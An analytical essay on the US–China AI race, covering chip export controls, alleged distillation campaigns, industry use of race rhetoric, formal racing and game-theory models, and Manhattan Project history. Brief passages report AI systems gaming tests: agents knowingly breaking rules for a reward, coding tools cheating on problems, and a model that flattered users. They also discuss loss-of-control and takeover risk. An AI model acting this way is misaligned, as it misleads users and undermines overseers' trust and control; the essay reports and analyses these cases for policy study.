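Washington began restricting China's access to chip technology before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Trump's first administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift because the new controls directly targeted the computing power behind the most capable AI. Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024.

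The policy then became erratic. In January 2025 Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trump's administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia sells to the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The administration later let the sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered national security experts in Washington, who were not satisfied by the "Winning the Race" plan while the government was allowing chip sales to China.

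In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again, because Chinese companies could get around them by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure US regulators use. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, whereas the largest American data centres use hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

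The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there end up in China. Qualifying American companies are exempt. The House committee had asked about Singapore after R1.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced the rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips", its term for AI chips in general, and disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

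China has responded to the controls by trying to make its own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described this effort to a House committee in April 2026. Chan (2026) compares it to the Manhattan Project in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China already had ambitious goals for semiconductors by 2014, but he argues that the action against Huawei and the controls of 2022 and 2023 made self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent in 2025. In its latest five-year plan, China promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

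In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for national self-reliance in AI, from chips to software. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance* describes this as a fairly recent change, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

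Chips therefore provide much better evidence than AI models that each side changes its behaviour because of the other. China is spending heavily on a secure chip supply, which it would have needed less urgently if American suppliers had remained reliable. But this does not show that China has joined a race to AGI, because a country would want chips that no foreign government can cut off even if it only needed them to run its factories.

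Chan thinks the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on when AI becomes decisive. People who expect AGI within two or three years will gladly accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for a delay now. But if they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy for decades, as electricity did, they should worry that the United States is giving up its best source of leverage for a short delay.

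### The dispute over copying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often use it to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the six companies used it. They say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use, used resellers and shared accounts to hide, and collected billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies describe copying as the core of the companies' strategy and add that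 the Chinese government was probably aware of it. That is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the copying, and would not make it a state programme.

Anthropic had earlier traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the same companies. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but thinks they explain only part of China's progress. He told the committee that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

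This disagreement matters for the claim that no country can stop alone. If the agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, those companies depend on American progress and would probably slow down if the American companies did. They would also speed up if the American companies raced ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that American progress speeds up Chinese companies even without copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

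If Chan is right, Chinese laboratories could continue without American models to learn from, though perhaps more slowly. Both accounts cast doubt on a long American lead in software. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and ASML's machines, but these depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. The same reasoning suggests that an American lead in chips could last longer than one in models.

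### How company leaders use the race

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published a study of technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the rivalry with China. One of them presented much of the research in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the arms-race argument to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. An official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. The claim resembles the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist.

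Other leaders used the argument against regulation. In 2018, facing senators after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, his company had been courting the Chinese government. His August 2026 essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, contains the line that Rendall and colleagues quote about speeding up American innovation and slowing rivals. That line can be used to justify both lighter rules at home and restrictions abroad.

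In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and cited competition with China as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry. The fund also opposes policies that it believes would help China.

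Companies have also used the race to ask for public money. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that treating economic and security goals as one contest wins American AI firms the support of their own government, and perhaps of other governments that want a chance to compete. Palantir and Scale AI, which both have large defence businesses, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in that period.

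The companies disagree about chip controls, though. Anthropic wants strict controls because it thinks China must not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which would like to sell the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks similarly preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than make its own. People who share a goal can honestly disagree about how to reach it, but if the need to beat China supports both selling the chips and banning them, it cannot be what decides the policy. In these cases a company's position on China usually matches its business interests.

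Commercial interest explains only part of the policy. Transformer reports that the chip controls of October 2022 owed much to officials and researchers who worried about AGI itself, some of whom came from research centres funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. These people feared both a Chinese lead and a catastrophe, and chip controls seemed to address the first risk without increasing the second. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior officials privately explained every move on AI as a way to keep China from winning.

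### What China is trying to do

The spending, chip controls and lighter rules would be easier to defend if China were racing to AGI. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers instead want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, science and government. His *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them and put them into physical products such as cars and robots. He warns that the United States risks pulling its whole economy into a giant bet on AGI.

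Official documents support his view. The "AI Plus" guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Spending is also consistent with his view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

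The spending is weaker evidence than it looks of whether Chinese companies want to race, because they have less capital and American controls limit the chips they can buy. Chan himself attributes their focus on efficiency partly to these constraints.

Some Chinese companies plainly want to build AGI. According to American Affairs, the heads of the start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu have each said that their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, an approach many Americans also propose. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. Other Chinese researchers think AGI will require robots or other machines that act in the physical world.

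Those who see China closing the gap put less weight on what its officials say, because leaders can change their minds in a week and, with laboratories only months behind, could act on a new goal quickly. In April 2026 Chan judged the best Chinese models to be several months or more behind the American ones, despite more than three years of chip controls. Developers download more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. China also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies are short of electricity for data centres. JPMorganChase argues in a report on the competition that leadership in AI could bring economic and first-mover advantages, and that military uses make the contest a matter of national security.

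Arbel and Tokson reply that the AI race has no finish line. A lead in AI is useful, like a lead in any major industry, but the follower keeps catching up. The only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and they think anyone who wants that should say so openly. They also think that talk of a race helps to create one. Their argument is weaker on superintelligence. They admit that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless, which is a good reason not to race but doesn't show that there is little to win.

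Part of the disagreement arises because "the race" can mean either a contest for users or a contest to build AGI. David Sacks has said that winning means a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. By that definition, the race is real and China is doing well in it. If winning means building AGI first, the public evidence points mostly to American companies competing with one another, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The case for dropping safety rules usually relies on the urgency of the contest to build AGI, while much of the evidence about China concerns the contest for users. Customers choose a model partly for its price and reliability, so a company trying to win them has less reason to skip testing than one that believes the first to AGI will rule the world.

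If Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would probably have to gather computing power that is now spread among many companies. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Such a move would be a better warning sign than another impressive model from a Chinese start-up, because it would show what the state intends as well as what a company can do.

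## How competition can lower safety

A company that believes the first to build AGI will rule the world has a reason to skip testing, but also a reason to test, because a disaster would hurt the winner too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this trade-off with a small mathematical model. Unlike the formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, it includes a catastrophe that everyone suffers. In this model, teams that fully understand the danger still skimp on safety.

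### The racing model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team switches on an AI.

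A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and one leads by Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the follower overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

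- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so it expects s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so it expects s(1 − e).

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

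Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If e is 1, the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3, and it would prefer that 30 percent chance of success to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to it. If e is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The follower then expects 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.2) or waits (0.5 × 0.6). If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

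How much the leader cuts corners depends on the follower's e, or how much the follower minds losing. If the follower is desperate not to lose, the leader will cut corners even if the leader would not much mind losing. A country that is ahead could therefore make its project safer by convincing its rival that it has little to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

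### More teams and more information

To find the average danger, the paper draws each team's ability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so when μ is large, ability matters more than recklessness. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
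| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If everyone's ability is known, for example, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in ability than two teams racing alone. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own ability and μ is high, because only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

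According to the paper's summary, the danger increases the more teams know, but its formulas only partly support this. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own ability and 42 percent if both abilities are public. As the paper's discussion acknowledges, teams that can see they are far apart in ability have no reason to take risks.

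Complete ignorance was easier to imagine in 2013, when researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. Companies that compare their models on public tests are much closer to the bottom row of the table.

### What luck changes

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The number m measures how decisive a lead is, and a team that leads its rival by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). A team with a 0.2-point lead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30.

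As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/e. As m approaches 0, teams gain nothing by cutting corners, so none take the risk. Races are therefore usually most dangerous when small advantages decide who wins.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is safer only when m exceeds 6. This matters for any agreement to slow down, because verifying one requires the kind of openness that is risky in both models when rivals are close and hostile.

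In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side's caution then partly protects the other, so both are less careful. This version probably fits AI better, since several companies train and release powerful models at once and an accident at the company in fourth place could still be serious.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the history of the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and sacrificing caution for speed. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the Second World War by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

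The follower may also be more patient than these models assume. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Nobody has measured e, μ or m for AI, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts. All the models also assume that more safety always means slower development. Some safety work does slow development, such as waiting for outside testers. But a developer also needs its AI systems to follow instructions reliably before it can sell them, and work on that can improve both safety and the product.

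### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say that no one can leave the race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. If the AI race fits this model, each country should build AI even though both would prefer that neither did.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing. Each can therefore reasonably cooperate or refuse, depending on what they expect the other to do.

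*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that the same race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. If only one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains what the other loses. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. If the side that builds it first loses control, everyone suffers a disaster.

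Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, a state that builds alone expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. The full payoffs, with state A's first, are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

| 5 percent chance of disaster | B pauses | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A builds** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, they are those of a stag hunt:

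| 20 percent chance of disaster | B pauses | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

In the second table, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because building alone would lower its payoff by 1. Pausing becomes the better response once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent, or 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good.

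Many people who work on AI think the risk is at least that high. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The best argument against a pause comes from Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the essay quotes at length. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate deters its rival from firing. But if building a superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that has paused cannot retaliate when it discovers its rival has cheated. Ash concludes that "there is no pause button".

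The essay replies that the switch to a stag hunt does not depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, but the worse losing is, the more trust a pause requires. In the second table, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If the harm from losing is 5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 71 percent. If the harm stays at 1 but the chance of disaster is only 12 percent, the threshold is about 81 percent. So even when a race has the payoffs of a stag hunt, two governments that distrust each other can both reasonably keep building.

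For a pause to work, both governments also have to take the danger seriously. If the United States puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and China puts it at 5 percent, China expects to gain by building while the United States pauses, and promises alone will not stop it.

The tables also make racing look better than it should, because they keep the chance of disaster the same whether one side builds or both do. In the racing model, competition raises that chance. If the chance is 20 percent when B builds alone, A would do better by building too, unless its entry pushed the chance above about 29 percent.

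Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person wants to sprint because Bob might, and trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. But if his running breaks the ice, being ahead won't help him.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people who are racing may be mistaken about their own interests. If several cities competed to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates, that wouldn't show that a city benefits from having one. Her point is strongest against people who treat the behaviour of AI companies as proof that the incentives to race can't be overcome. It is weaker if racing is good for the people who choose to race and bad for everyone else. Grace recognises this possibility, noting that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might.

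Rivals sometimes choose not to pursue a useful technology, even without a treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of human cloning and genetic modification, which could make a country more competitive but which hardly any country pursues, because of ethical concerns and stigma. The comparison with AI is limited, since a cloned child takes decades to grow up and cloning isn't expected to give a country a quick military advantage.

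Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, give a different argument for seeing AI as a stag hunt. They point out that more than one side can have the same AI model, since anyone can run DeepSeek's openly released models. They think countries have more to gain from trading and preventing dangerous mistakes together than from working alone. This describes AI products well, but it applies less to superintelligence, because the people who fear a Chinese lead are worried about military and political power, and two rivals cannot both have more of that than the other.

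### What a short lead is good for

The models and games above end when one side wins. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what happens next, and what the United States should do with its lead if it reaches AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have a strong reason to hurry.

Gwern considers what a government could do with a lead over China in AGI. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking them, or seek United Nations approval to ban rival AGIs and bomb the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with Beijing to appease it. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10 percent. The aggressive options risk a war between nuclear powers, and the peaceful ones let the lead disappear. Gwern also rejects asking the AGI for a better plan, since it may only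 be able to suggest plans the government has already refused to carry out.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to spend part of the lead on safety and then use American strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China refrained from attacking first and then either accepted American terms or could be disarmed with bearable losses. The US government would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home.

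The answer to Gwern's question also affects how dangerous the race is, because e depends on how much a team thinks it would lose by coming second. If a year's lead brings only a year of faster growth, e is low and the leader can be careful. If a year is long enough for the leader to disarm a rival permanently, e is close to 1. People who want their country to win therefore give the other side more reason to take risks when they argue convincingly that the winner would gain a lot.

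### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or the AI could escape human control.

At most one country can win an AI race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. This matters more if American talk of a race is what draws China into one.

War could start in several ways. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might let machines decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Both sides might also go to war thinking they are likely to win, because AI can't be counted like planes or missiles. Or one side might attack to stop the other from gaining a permanent lead.

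Rendall and colleagues doubt that a deliberate attack of this kind is likely now. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it. An attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The dispute over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make such a crisis worse.

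The danger of losing control of AI has no real parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but they can't easily tell why a system behaves that way or whether it will continue when circumstances change. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. A race may let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone, because it leaves less time to solve this problem, takes people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

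Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection on the AGI race that faster development might make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of guessing would give states fewer chances to miscalculate. Once AGI arrived, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

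Besides speed, her argument depends on openness. It assumes that governments can see roughly how much compute their rivals use and how well their models perform, but racing states have good reasons to hide both. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so she is mainly arguing against a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that he expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and shortening it further would mostly reduce the time available for safety work.

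James Fearon replies that even the winner of an AI race would struggle to escape nuclear retaliation. It would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an attack that nobody could rehearse, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can bid higher. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

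If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can survive losing the race, so the strongest military argument for hurrying is wrong. In that case e should be well below 1, and both sides can be more cautious. But this only helps if leaders believe him. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

Fearon's argument does not cover loss of control either. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. A country's nuclear weapons may deter other governments, but they offer little protection against a system inside its own data centres.

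### What companies have done under pressure

Some companies account for competition in their safety policies. According to Brundage, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each state that the company may relax its safeguards if others do.

A clause like this is sensible because a careful company may do little good by holding back a dangerous model if a careless rival has already released one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The clauses fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies are in effect offering to keep their safeguards as long as the others do. The clauses allow companies to relax their safeguards, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so.

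Brundage also thinks companies are already cutting corners on testing. By September 2025, developers' reports on new models typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

Part of this could be progress, since testers get faster with practice. Brundage replies that if better methods explained all of it, companies would catch more of the known problems before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems.

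These cases show that faulty models reached the public, but not that competition was the reason. A company with no rivals might also have failed to notice the model's flattery, or released the model early for the revenue. The shorter testing times are better evidence, though developers were also releasing models more often during that period, with smaller changes to test each time. Internal records of a company dropping planned tests after a rival's announcement would be much clearer evidence.

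Security is a stronger example for Brundage because it rests partly on the companies' own forecasts. He cites RAND research that found frontier developers were years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state attackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or a few years. They are going ahead even though, if both estimates are right, they will have models worth stealing before they can protect them.

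## Whether big government projects start arms races

Opponents of a single national project for AI often argue that it would start the race it was meant to win. Their argument usually combines the claims that big government projects provoke rivals, bring forward technology that would have come later, and continue after the reason for them has gone. Each claim can be true without the others. For instance, a country working in complete secrecy could speed up a technology without provoking anybody until it had finished.

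### The case against an AI Manhattan Project

The best-known warning is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper describes a scenario in which the US government uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound, where top researchers try to build superintelligence. The aim would be a "strategic monopoly", or complete dominance over every other country.

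They think China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it expected the Americans to succeed. China would have to accept the Americans' terms if they succeeded, and would suffer along with everyone else if they lost control of the AI.

The project would also be very hard to hide. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect hostile countermeasures, possibly including sabotage.

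They sketch several scenarios for the project, and tension rises sharply in most of them. In one, the American project outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. So even a failed project could do a lot of diplomatic damage.

The argument is strongest against the project Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The congressional commission would instead have left the work to existing companies, which already have enormous, visible data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. If China tolerates those, it isn't obvious why government money would make it attack.

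Their best answer is probably that a government which openly seeks dominance gives its rival little reason to hope for the best. If so, the declared aim does more harm than the money. American officials have declared this aim openly. In early 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

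### The Manhattan Project

The United States began work on the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that fission might lead to a bomb, and Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) finds that American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942, just as their own work moved from research to production.

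In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The Americans did not expect to have their own bombs until a year later. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as he was and might have started sooner. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

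That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicists continued a small reactor programme. Although the two sides knew roughly the same physics, each was wrong about the other. The German physicists thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

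Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, guessed that the Manhattan Project would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion and at its peak employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Secrecy hid the overruns, because only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) puts the cost at a little under 1 percent of American spending on the war.

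By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher and could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. They saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he refused to treat this as final while reports kept arriving that Germany had enough raw material.

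Other officials changed their language. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of them that there had been a serious race early in the effort. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been entirely convinced until spring 1945.

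Groves couldn't rule out a secret German project just by failing to find one. But his standard of proof was so high that he could hardly have met it before Germany surrendered. A government that applied the same standard to a possible secret Chinese AGI project could justify racing for as long as China kept any secrets.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, left the bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He told the story publicly only in 1985. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) cautions that the usual version, in which Rotblat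 left purely out of ethical conviction, is too simple.

The reason others most often gave Rotblat for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

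A larger group objected in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Szilard and 69 colleagues from the Chicago laboratory wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that the danger of an atomic attack on America during the war was now "averted". They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control, every city would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. The United States bombed Hiroshima 20 days after the petition. Officials later sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important", probably to retaliate against them.

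The Manhattan Project clearly outlived the fear that had started it, but the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue. Bush had told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the intended target were Japan. The aim gradually changed from deterring Hitler to using the bomb on a country that had none, and most of those working on the project had no say in the change.

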